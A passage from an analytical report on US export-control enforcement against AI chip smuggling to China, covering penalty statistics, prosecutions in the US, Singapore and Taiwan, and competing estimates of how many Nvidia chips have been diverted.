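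BIS could deny further licences to a buyer that refuses an inspection, but this works only while the buyer still wants American chips. Chinese companies still want them, judging by black-market prices. But while legal H200 shipments are stalled, a buyer that already has its chips may lose little by refusing an inspection.

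## What penalties do

Most cases that investigators open end well before a trial. In the 2025 fiscal year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent 455 warning letters, detained goods 705 times and seized them 232 times, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. It completed 53 administrative cases, and courts convicted 65 people and companies it had investigated. These figures cover all controlled goods, from rifles to aircraft parts. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* lists end-use checks, cargo detentions and whistleblowers as common starting points for a case. BIS then often pursues civil penalties while the Justice Department looks for evidence of a crime.

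### Maximum and actual penalties

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the maximum penalties. According to Peters (2026), the assistant secretary of commerce in charge of export enforcement, the civil maximum is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. A person who wilfully breaks the rules also faces up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation. Prosecutors usually add other charges, such as smuggling or money laundering, which have their own maximum penalties.

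The flat amount matters mainly for small sales. Haas Automation agreed to pay $1.5 million over machine parts worth $29,254, because BIS counted 42 violations. For a $100 million order of AI servers, the maximum penalty is twice the value of the sale, or $200 million.

BIS seldom imposes the maximum penalty, which makes the $252.5 million that Applied Materials agreed to pay in February 2026 uncommon, according to Mondaq. The company had sent chipmaking equipment to China through South Korea, and it paid exactly twice what the equipment was worth. Companies that report themselves usually pay much less. The engineering firm Exyte disclosed its own violations and paid $1.5 million, when the maximum was $5.7 million, according to Arnold & Porter (2026). The chipmaker GlobalFoundries, which also reported itself, sent $17.1 million worth of silicon wafers to a blacklisted Chinese company and paid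 $500,000, about 3 percent of their value.

Prison terms vary just as much. One man convicted in the 2025 fiscal year of sending chipmaking equipment to a blacklisted Chinese company got four months and a $5,000 fine. Another, who sent accelerometers to Hong Kong, got two years of probation. A man who shipped guns and ammunition to North Korea got eight years. When news reports say a chip smuggler could face decades in prison, that figure is the sum of the maximum sentences for each charge.

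BIS can also deny a person or company export privileges. A denial order bars the target from any transaction involving goods under US export rules, and bars others from supplying it with those goods. BIS issued 29 such orders after criminal convictions in the 2025 fiscal year, some lasting ten years, and most of the people affected had smuggled guns or ammunition. BIS can also impose a temporary order before a conviction, as it has with several Russian airlines, or suspend an order and keep it as a threat, as it did with Applied Materials.

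A denial order would hurt a server builder more than most fines, because the builder could no longer buy Nvidia's chips. Adding a foreign firm to the Entity List has a similar effect and requires even less proof, as in Megaspeed's case.

Keith Self, a Republican congressman, introduced the ECRA Penalty Increase Act in November 2025. According to a press release from his office, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025), the bill would raise the basic civil maximum from $300,000 (the statutory figure, before adjustment for inflation) to $1.2 million, and the alternative maximum from twice the value of the transaction to four times. The maximum for a $100 million server order would rise from $200 million to $400 million, so half the chance of punishment would be enough to make the deal unprofitable. The higher maximum would help only if BIS sought a fine close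 to it and the company could pay.

BIS also wants ten years instead of five to bring a case, according to the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2026). Investigators could then punish older violations, but they would have less reason to hurry.

### When a seller answers for a resale

A company is liable for its own unlicensed export even if it made an honest mistake, but it is liable for a buyer's later resale only if it knew what the buyer would do. Under the regulations, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that something is true or will happen. The authorities can infer this awareness if a company consciously disregarded what it knew or deliberately avoided finding out. A company that suspects its customer and deliberately avoids asking is therefore in the same legal position as one that knows the goods are going to China, while a company that was only careless has a better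 defence.

A red flag is a fact suggesting that the buyer, the destination or the use is not what the order claims. A seller who sees one must ask questions before going ahead. If the answers are convincing, the seller can proceed. Otherwise the seller should refuse the order, or give BIS the facts and apply for a licence. In May 2025 BIS published a list of red flags for AI chips, including an order for servers that the data centre lacks the power, cooling or space to run.

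The August 2025 complaint against two people who ran ALX Solutions, a California company, gives examples of such signs. Prosecutors allege that ALX sold chips to companies with no apparent means of using them, named freight companies as the final users, and was paid by firms that received no chips. ALX was founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips it sold. A bank or supplier that compared those two dates would have had reason to look further.

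US officials and Nvidia disagree about how much a seller must notice when it deals with a buyer like OBON, the Thai company in the Supermicro case. Under the legal definition, neither the missing data centre space nor a growth plan settles whether Nvidia had knowledge. A growth plan resolves a red flag only if it includes a site and a power supply that somebody can check. The officials' criticism is not a charge, and to punish Nvidia for the resale, BIS would have to show what Nvidia's staff knew at the time.

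The November 2026 rule makes this easier because an exporter is presumed to have knowledge when a foreign data centre does not supply enough information. The exporter therefore has to get that information before the sale, instead of waiting for something to look suspicious.

### What the penalty totals contain

BIS imposed about $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. Administrative penalties rose from $10 million to $108 million, and criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution rose from $6 million to $216 million. Indictments and arrests rose from 112 to 162. The agency presents these figures as evidence that it has restored "the power of deterrence".

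Hardly any of this money came from AI chip cases. The largest penalties were against Cadence Design Systems, an American company that makes software and hardware for designing chips. It had sold $45 million worth of these tools and related technology to China's National University of Defense Technology, a blacklisted military university that was using another name. Cadence's civil penalty of $95.3 million was 88 percent of the civil total for the 2025 fiscal year, and its criminal fine of $78.5 million was 93 percent of the criminal total. BIS suspended half of the civil penalty on condition that Cadence paid the criminal fine, so the totals may include money that Cadence will never pay.

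The next largest sum came from a case in which a court ordered John Walker to forfeit $70.2 million over a fraud involving unlicensed mechanics and pilots and helicopter parts sent to the Philippines. This was 86 percent of the year's forfeitures. His company, Hansen Helicopters, also paid a $4.9 million fine.

Without Cadence and the helicopter case, the 2025 total falls from $324 million to about $75 million. Morrison Foerster says Cadence also forfeited $45 million, which does not appear in BIS's list of convictions. If the total includes that sum, the other cases account for only about $30 million. That $30 million is still nearly twice the 2024 total, but the increase is much smaller than the one in BIS's headline figures.

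None of the convictions or administrative orders that BIS lists for fiscal year 2025 concerned AI chips, though the list omits two sealed sentences. The largest group involved guns. Prosecutors did charge nine people that year in three AI chip cases: ALX; Operation Gatekeeper, which concerned at least $160 million worth of chips; and a Florida case built around a company called Janford Realtor. If BIS counts each person once, these nine make up roughly 6 percent of the 162.

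The totals for 2026 will probably be higher, again largely because of one company. The Applied Materials settlement alone is more than twice the administrative total for 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has said that administrative penalties had already doubled from the year before, according to Torres Trade Law. Almost all the chip-related penalties of early 2026 concerned sales to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, according to the research firm Kharon. Those cases matter for China's ability to make its own chips, but they provide little evidence about the risk of smuggling Nvidia chips.

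### Why the totals rose

A few large cases explain most of the increase in money, but not the increase in indictments and arrests, since Cadence adds only one or two to that count. BIS may have been enforcing the rules more actively. Its enforcement arm had $87 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and BIS has since asked to raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, according to the trade consultant Ford. Most of that funding came too late to explain the 2025 figures, but BIS may still have put more of its existing staff on serious cases. Peters said it had concentrated on areas likely to maximise deterrence.

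More people may also have been breaking the rules. Peters told Congress that violators were diverting more and using more complex networks, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that enforcement had restored deterrence. He may well be right, though he was asking for money and so had reason to stress the threat.

Investigators could tell whether a rise in violations came from more enforcement or more evasion if they knew how many shipments they had examined. Suppose they examine 1,000 shipments chosen at random in one year and find 20 violations. If they examine 2,000 the next year and find 40, enforcement has doubled and the rate of evasion is unchanged. If they examine only 1,000 the next year and still find 40, the rate of evasion has doubled. BIS does not choose its investigations at random or publish such figures, so either explanation could account for the rise from 112 to 162.

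The Volkov Law Group's *Trade Enforcement* describes 2025 as a slower year than 2024 for criminal trade enforcement, which the firm attributes to the change of administration. Its review also covers sanctions, so it need not conflict with the count that shows a rise.

Penalties also come long after the offences. Cadence sold to the military university from 2015 to 2021, mostly before the chip rules existed. A large penalty in 2025 can therefore be evidence of both good enforcement in 2025 and widespread evasion years earlier.

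Peters pointed out that his office brings in more than it costs. In the 2025 fiscal year it generated $192 million in penalties and more than $81 million in forfeitures. These sums may be a good argument for a budget committee, but they are a poor measure of deterrence, because the office would collect nothing if fear of punishment stopped every violation.

### From the sale to the charge

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a small company near Los Angeles. An indictment from two days earlier accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China in 2023 and 2024, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The charges are conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300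 million of computer servers* reports that the maximum sentences add up to 50 years. A court has not yet tested the allegations.

One order shows how the scheme allegedly worked. In January 2024, Lui sent an American manufacturer a purchase order for 27 servers with Nvidia H100 chips, priced at about $7.6 million. A packing list shows the servers went from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of his alleged partners emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all 27 had gone on to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). If the email is genuine, the official learned of the diversion long before the arrest.

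Between January and October 2024, Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia. The indictment came nearly two years later. At the price of the January order, $300 million would buy about 1,060 servers, or 8,500 chips if each server held eight. A single buyer using all of them in one place could have completed a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a little under a year, and so two such runs before the arrest. The real capacity was probably lower, because some of the servers contained older A100 chips and there may have been several buyers. Even so, punishing Lui now could not undo what the chips had already done.

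Prosecutors need time to trace bank transfers and obtain records from abroad, and they may keep a case secret while they look for other suspects. Peters testified that his resources were "spread thin", which may also cause delays. A smuggler who sees no arrests for two years may conclude that there won't be any.

Asian prosecutors have acted under their own laws, with different results:

| Case | Goods | Alleged conduct | First charges | Main accusations |
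|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lui, United States | Over $300 million in servers | 2023 to 2024 | September 2026 | Export violations, smuggling, money laundering |
| Aperia, Singapore | Servers from Dell, Supermicro and Asus | November 2023 to February 2025 | February 2025 | Fraud, money laundering |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 130 Nvidia B300 servers | After the B300's launch in 2025 | August 2026 | Breach of trust, forgery |

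Singapore brought its first charges much sooner after the alleged offences. Police acted on an anonymous tip and charged three men in February 2025, the month the alleged offences ended. Police accuse executives of the Aperia Group of telling the manufacturers that an Aperia company would use the servers itself, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. They have also barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts, so suspects can lose the use of their property well before a trial.

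The trial has been slow to start. By July 2026 the four people then accused had not entered pleas, according to *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026). CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) reports that in November prosecutors charged a fifth, Shi Bingzhe, with 41 counts of consenting to money laundering by two companies he helped run. The companies had bought 917 servers worth more than $100 million from Aperia. Each count carries up to ten years in prison, and his next hearing is on 4 January 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*.

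Singapore's prosecutors accuse the defendants of lying to the suppliers of the servers, so they do not have to prove that any chip reached China. The servers went to Malaysia, and the home affairs minister said in 2025 that it was unclear whether they stayed there. Relying on this charge makes a conviction easier, but it also means that a smuggler who told no lies in Singapore might face little risk of prosecution there.

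Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, accuse a group of forging papers to show that 130 servers would stay on the island. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) reports that 74 of them reached Chinese buyers by indirect routes and that customs officers stopped the other 56, which the group had declared as bound for Japan. Stan counts nine defendants, while *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) counts eight, probably because it excludes a defendant accused only of siphoning money from a distributor.

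The defendants include an employee of Nvidia's Taiwan operation and two from Supermicro. American courts often attribute to a company what its employees learned while doing their jobs, so the case could matter for the companies too. But the charge of breach of trust, which usually means betraying an employer or client, suggests that prosecutors see at least some of the companies as victims.

Convictions for AI chip smuggling are still rare. A defendant in Operation Gatekeeper, who had received more than $50 million in transfers originating in China, has pleaded guilty. One of the three men in the Supermicro case has also pleaded guilty.

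### Whether penalties change behaviour

Kessler believes that penalties change how companies behave. He said that too many businesses used to see export controls as a cost of doing business, and that "all of that has changed dramatically". He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the total penalties BIS imposed on offenders don't show how other companies responded.

There are better reasons to think that established companies respond to penalties. Even a small chance of a large fine can outweigh a distributor's ordinary profit margin, and losing export privileges could put the distributor out of business. Exyte's self-reporting also suggests that some firms fear what will happen if BIS finds out first. Companies other than exporters are now at risk too. Morrison Foerster advises banks to watch for payments from companies that do not appear on the shipping papers, and cloud companies to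 record who uses their chips. When banks and freight companies are careful, smuggling becomes a little more expensive.

Smugglers can avoid careful companies or deceive them. Janford Realtor never sold any property, according to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*, and prosecutors say it was a front for buying chips. A company like that has no reputation to lose, but it still has to buy from somebody who does. A supplier that fears a fine ought to find it easy to spot a real estate firm ordering AI processors.

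Peters himself has complained that companies too often treat BIS penalties as "a mere cost of doing business". A company deciding whether to make an illegal sale should compare the fine with what it would earn from that sale. By that measure the Applied Materials penalty was severe, because it was twice the value of the goods, even though it was only about 1 percent of the company's annual revenue. The complaint fits the GlobalFoundries case better, because the penalty there was smaller than an ordinary profit margin. BIS has a good reason for such leniency, since few companies would report themselves if it always demanded the maximum. But a company that expects to pay 3 percent has little financial reason to prevent mistakes.

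Fines may also fall on honest firms that misunderstand the rules. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) warns that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen. Punishing a company for an unintentional violation gives other companies a reason to hire lawyers but does not deter smugglers.

American prosecutors often cannot reach the people who organise and pay for smuggling. In Operation Gatekeeper, the defendants allegedly worked with employees of a logistics company in Hong Kong and an AI company in mainland China. The organisers can replace anyone who is arrested, although each arrest may make the next recruit more expensive or harder to find.

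The timing of the cases gives some support to the pessimists. If the allegations are true, the group in Taiwan was moving B300 servers after Singapore's arrests of February 2025 had made news around the world, and the Janford defendants carried on after the ALX arrests that August. But prosecutions are a biased sample, because they leave out anyone who was deterred, such as a seller who read about the Singapore arrests and turned down an order.

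Penalties probably restrain manufacturers, distributors and banks, but there is much less evidence that they restrain brokers. Longer maximum sentences are unlikely to deter more brokers while charges take years and courts have convicted so few chip smugglers.

Stopping shipments has a more immediate effect. American agents disrupted two of the four exports in the Janford case. The defendants had already delivered about 400 A100s, but the interrupted shipments contained H100s and H200s, which are several times as powerful. A prison sentence after delivery could not have kept those chips from the buyer. Yet seizures alone may not make smuggling unprofitable. The group in Taiwan lost 56 of its 130 servers. If the other 74 sold for three times their cost, the revenue would have covered the cost of 222 servers, leaving a large profit that only a penalty could then take away.

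## How much evasion takes place

Smugglers hide their deliveries, so researchers have to estimate them from indirect evidence. They can add up the known cases and increase the total to allow for undiscovered ones. They can also count the people who sell banned chips in China and multiply by how many each one sells, or compare records that ought to match, such as Malaysia's exports to China and China's imports from Malaysia.

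Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled grow quickly as the standard of proof falls. A plea deal by one company, Hao Global, supports a figure of 1,776 H100s. Prosecutors and journalists have reported diverted or missing chips equal to almost 300,000 H100s. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had delivered about 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true number was between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

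### Scaling up the known cases

Epoch AI began with a database of alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts that had clearly failed. Its dozen entries add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The second figure is higher because many of the chips are newer models, such as the B200, which counts as about 2.5 H100s. The smallest entry involves a student with six chips, while the two largest, Supermicro with 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed with 111,000, make up about nine-tenths of the total.

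Some of these allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore assumes about 80 percent of the reporting is accurate, and also discounts the two largest cases. For Supermicro, it counts between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers, because the indictment says most were diverted but explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. For Megaspeed, it counts between zero and 50,000 chips.

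The next step is to allow for smuggling that nobody has discovered:

total smuggled = corrected allegations ÷ detection rate.

The midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for all the cases add up to about 190,000 H100-equivalents, and 80 percent of that is about 150,000. The table uses two starting figures, the full alleged total (rounded to 300,000) and this corrected total of 150,000.

| Assumed detection rate | Total if every allegation is right | Total after the corrections |
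|---|---|---|
| 80% | 375,000 | 190,000 |
| 60% | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| 25% | 1.2 million | 600,000 |
| 10% | 3 million | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI uses a simulation that repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, instead of using midpoints, and calculates the total each time. The totals have a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The rough calculation in the table gives similar figures, and changing the detection rate alone can change its result by a factor of eight.

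### Where the detection rate comes from

Epoch AI's main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent for the detection rate, with a median of 25 percent, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent, with a median of 24.5 percent. The model probably uses the footnote's range. Such simulations commonly set the median at the geometric mean of the two limits, which is 24.5 percent for 10 and 60 but 28 percent for 10 and 80. The choice of range mainly affects the low end of the smuggling estimate, since a high detection rate implies little hidden smuggling.

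Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on research into the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 percent) and corporate fraud (about 33 percent). It considers these closer to chip smuggling than the drug trade is, because they involve financial deception.

The comparison is imperfect, and two differences suggest that the detection rate for chips could be lower than 25 percent. A tax authority can audit a random sample of returns to estimate how much evasion it usually misses, but BIS has no list of smugglers to sample. Nobody has a reason to complain about a smuggled server that works, whereas corporate fraud often comes to light when the company runs out of money.

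Investigators are more likely to discover large schemes than small ones. Suppose one ring smuggles 80,000 chips and a hundred smaller operations smuggle 800 each. If investigators find the ring and five of the smaller operations, they have found about 6 percent of the operations but more than half of the chips. The share of tax evaders or fraudulent companies that are caught may therefore be too low an estimate of the share of smuggled computing power that is found.

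The detection rate for past smuggling also rises with time. BIS put a hold on shipments to the customer in the Supermicro case long before the indictment made the allegations public, and other investigations may still be secret. The case against Greg Lui, which involves perhaps 8,500 chips from 2023 and 2024, became public in October 2026 and isn't in Epoch AI's table. Including it would add about 3 percent to the database and hardly change the estimate, but a few more cases like Supermicro would change it more.

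### Counting the sellers

Epoch AI's second estimate is based on sales in China. Every smuggled chip has to reach a user there, so the number sold should roughly match the number diverted from the legal supply chain. These sales can be counted because sellers have to advertise. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to have banned chips.

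Epoch AI assumes that in 2024 between 38 and 150 sellers each moved between 204 and 12,000 smuggled chips. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, which gives a total of roughly 118,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, because some buyers arrange their own imports. Dividing by 0.82 raises the total to about 144,000. The simulation gives a higher total because a few very large sellers raise it more than many small ones lower it.

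For 2025, Epoch AI widened its range to between 20 and 200 sellers because fewer reporters had counted them. It also raised its upper estimate of how much one seller could move while the H20 was banned, after the Financial Times reported that a single reseller had sold almost $400 million worth of chips in about three months. The estimate based on seller counts is about 700,000 H100-equivalents for both years combined, with a 90 percent interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

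The weakest input is the number of chips per seller, which Epoch AI took from CNAS. News reports collected by CNAS suggested an average of about 200 chips per seller per year. At that rate, 75 sellers would sell 15,000 chips, about a tenth of what the model implies. CNAS chose a much higher range because reporters had also found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. Such deals show that some sellers are large, but not how many, so this estimate depends on a guess that is roughly as uncertain as the detection rate.

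### How 660,000 comes out of the two estimates

Epoch AI combined its two estimates by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to the estimate based on known cases. If one draw gives 300,000 and the other 1.5 million, an equally weighted average is 900,000, and both extremes disappear. Epoch AI notes that this method raises the median and narrows the interval. The combined median of 660,000 is higher than a weighted average of the two medians would be.

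The narrower interval makes the result look more certain than it is. Averaging two estimates reduces error when their errors are unrelated, but both of these rely partly on the same news reports. If the simulation picked one of the two estimates at random each time instead of averaging them, the 90 percent interval would run from roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million.

Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000. That seems too confident, because the known cases come to only about 150,000 after its own corrections, and the low end of its estimate from those cases is 180,000. The total is unlikely to be below 300,000, but it would be if investigators had found more than half of the smuggling.

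The claim that smuggled chips supply about a third of China's computing power depends on what else is counted. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports or domestic production. Adding 660,000 smuggled ones brings the total to nearly 1.9 million, 35 percent of them smuggled. Across Epoch AI's interval for the number of smuggled chips, that share ranges from about 19 to 57 percent. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

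### Why the other estimates agree

Two earlier estimates are within Epoch AI's range. CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, added an estimate for 2025 and arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. Epoch AI converted the CNAS figure to this unit.

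| Source | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

CNAS's and ChinaTalk's figures for 2024 differ because ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as an H100. In its conversion, Epoch AI assumes that about a third were older A100s, which have less than a third of an H100's computing power. For 2025, Epoch AI's estimate is higher mainly because it thinks about half of the smuggled chips were Blackwells, which include the B200 and B300.

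The agreement between the three estimates only weakly confirms them, because they are not independent. ChinaTalk used CNAS's number for 2024 and a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI used CNAS's figures for sellers and their sales. If CNAS overestimated how much a typical seller sells, the error would affect all three estimates.

ChinaTalk also shows how sensitive such models are to the latest news. Its median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment, although the indictment concerned chips that had already been shipped. The author warns that every new data point can change the result wildly.

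A separate ChinaTalk article used a more independent method. It estimated that China would need about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power to train and run its AI models. ChinaTalk's count of chips from all sources, including about a million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad, reached nearly the same total. But this agreement is a poor check on the amount smuggled, because doubling that amount would raise the total by only 16 percent, far less than the total's uncertainty.

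CNAS suspected that its number might be too high, because it had concentrated on how smuggling could succeed and had probably underestimated the difficulties. Later events suggest that the number was too low. CNAS gave only a 20 percent chance that smugglers in 2024 were using cloud companies as fronts to buy directly from server builders, as well as from smaller resellers. Prosecutors say the buyer in the Supermicro case began making such direct purchases that year.

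### Malaysian exports and Chinese imports

Customs records provide a check that doesn't require guessing the detection rate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices and mix of chips in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate.

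Smuggling would explain why Malaysia's records are incomplete but China's are not. Someone smuggling servers into China has good reason to deceive Malaysian customs, which might stop the shipment, but less reason to deceive Chinese customs, since China allows trade in these chips. Still, Epoch AI says only that the records are consistent with smuggling on this scale.

Mismatched trade records can also have innocent explanations. Statistical offices usually record imports by the country where the goods were made, and exports by the destination the exporter names. If a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a distributor in Hong Kong that resells it in Shenzhen, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, reports that Supermicro's new plant in Johor, Malaysia, can ship up to 5,000 server racks a month, and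 the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn also assembles servers there.

Trade categories for computers do not reliably separate servers with restricted chips from the many servers without them. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values do not, but that can explain only a small part of a sixfold difference.

If the gap comes from sales through Hong Kong, Malaysia's records should show large server exports to Hong Kong. Those exports would not prove that the trade was legal, because some smugglers also ship through Hong Kong. Traders told the Financial Times that merchants in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia often sent servers to Hong Kong and then across the border to Shenzhen. The gap could also understate smuggling, since it misses servers declared as something else in China or sent to China through other countries.

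Other trade figures are easier to misread. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, more than four times as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of these systems may have gone on to China, but Malaysia was also building data centres, and buyers were hurrying to import before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect. CNAS treated Singapore's 18 percent share of Nvidia's revenue as a sign of diversion. Nvidia says that many customers handle billing in Singapore and that less than 2 percent of its revenue came from chips shipped there.

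Records of individual shipments are better evidence that smuggling takes place, but they cover very little of it. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China from 2023 to 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian records. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named in the documents. C4ADS gets most of its funding from the US government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

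### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that the United States blacklisted in November 2026, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Bloomberg took that number from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, and more than half of the chips were Blackwells, according to the Thai news outlet Thairath. When Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips.

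The difference of 50,000 chips is large enough to need an explanation, but it doesn't show that they are in China. When Nvidia counted, some could have been in warehouses, in transit, or at sites it did not visit. Megaspeed could also have sold some to another company in the region. These explanations become less convincing the longer Megaspeed fails to show the chips or sales records.

US officials also noticed that Megaspeed was importing more chips than its disclosed data centres could hold, according to Tom's Hardware, which strengthens the case that some of the chips were elsewhere. C4ADS found that the company has a complicated ownership structure and that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Such ties could give Megaspeed a reason to send chips there, but they are not evidence that it did. Better evidence would be serial numbers showing that the missing chips are in Chinese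 servers, or shipping papers showing that they crossed the border.

How analysts treat the missing chips strongly affects the estimate. At the midpoint of Epoch AI's range, with its 80 percent allowance for accuracy, Megaspeed adds about 44,000 H100-equivalents to the known cases. Dividing that number by a detection rate of 24.5 percent gives 180,000. If all the missing chips turned up in Malaysian warehouses, a rough version of the estimate from known cases would fall by more than a quarter.

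### Nvidia and the officials

Nvidia has claimed that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*. CNAS quotes the company as saying that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit".

American officials have long taken the opposite view. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that Washington had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). Free Malaysia Today's *US senator urges help for Malaysia to curb chip smuggling* (2025) reported that US officials believed Malaysia was one of a few countries where organised groups were smuggling American chips to China. These statements show that the US government was worried, but they contain no estimate of how many chips were smuggled.

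Guilty pleas in two of the American cases contradict Nvidia's denial that its chips were being diverted, unless Nvidia meant only that it had no evidence of its own at the time. Nvidia could more easily defend the claim that diversion is a small part of its business. Epoch AI's central estimate is that diverted chips make up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, though they would make up about a third of China's.

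Nvidia and government officials both have an interest in how much smuggling people believe takes place, because Nvidia wants fewer restrictions on its sales and officials who want larger budgets benefit if the threat looks serious. The strongest evidence of large-scale diversion comes from the Supermicro case, in which prosecutors have sales records and a guilty plea, but the number of servers that reached China is still only alleged. The evidence shows that smugglers have moved thousands of chips, and they have probably moved more than 100,000, but it is not good enough to tell reliably whether the total is 300,000 H100-equivalents or a million.

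### What is known about 2026

Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved about three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, although the number of chips rose by only two-thirds. Its estimate stops at the end of 2025. It did not predict whether the growth would continue, but noted that the disruption of several large operations might reduce smuggling.

Seizures show that the trade was still active in 2026. On 15 October, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 30 AI servers declared as electronic components, according to Reuters' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. Customs suspects that the same group had planned four other shipments, including one of 72 servers that officers stopped in June, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Customs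 has not named the destination.

These seizures are small compared with the estimated trade. If each of the 102 servers held eight B200s, they contained about 2,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's central estimate implies that smugglers delivered that many every two days in 2025. The comparison covers one suspected group at one airport, so it does not show what share of smuggled chips customs officers intercept. It also does not show whether smuggling continued at its 2025 pace.

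The Supermicro prosecution may have reduced the flow of smuggled chips. The alleged route delivered about 106,000 H100-equivalents over two years, using the midpoint of Epoch AI's range, or a sixth of the central estimate of the total smuggled.

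## When repeated undeterred evasion undermines a restriction

Some evasion stays small because it is risky. A smuggler gets a few servers into China, fears that customs officers now know the route, and waits a year before trying again. Other smugglers have no reason to wait, so they deliver whenever a customer orders. Their evasion is undeterred because the prospect of a penalty doesn't reduce how often or how much they smuggle. *The policy construction of illegal markets* defines weak enforcement similarly, as a low risk of arrest combined with penalties too small to deter. One of its examples is money laundering in the United States, where courts convict barely 1,000 people a year although tens of thousands probably launder significant sums.

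A customer can do much more with a recurring supply of chips. Someone who may never get a second delivery can run small experiments on the first, while a customer who can reorder every month can sign contracts for a building and its electricity and plan a large training run.

### A growing stock of chips

Suppose smugglers deliver 200,000 H100-equivalents a year and each chip lasts five years. Buyers have 200,000 after one year, 600,000 after three and one million after five. From then on they retire as many chips each year as they receive, so the stock levels off:

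stock = yearly deliveries × years of use.

If evaders obtained 2,000 chips a year, their stock would level off at 10,000. Even if one buyer owned them all, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 290 days. A million chips could complete 34 such runs in a hundred days.

The stock is smaller if many chips fail early. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) estimated that about 5 percent of A100s fail each year in heavy use, which would reduce the stock from a million to roughly 900,000. The paper also cites Titan, an older supercomputer whose graphics chips failed at a rate of about 28 percent a year. At that rate, the stock would level off at about 580,000.

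Better chips have the opposite effect. According to CNAS, performance per dollar doubles roughly every two years. Smugglers who spent the same amount each year would therefore deliver 800,000 H100-equivalents in the fifth year instead of 200,000. The stock would reach about 2.2 million that year and keep growing.

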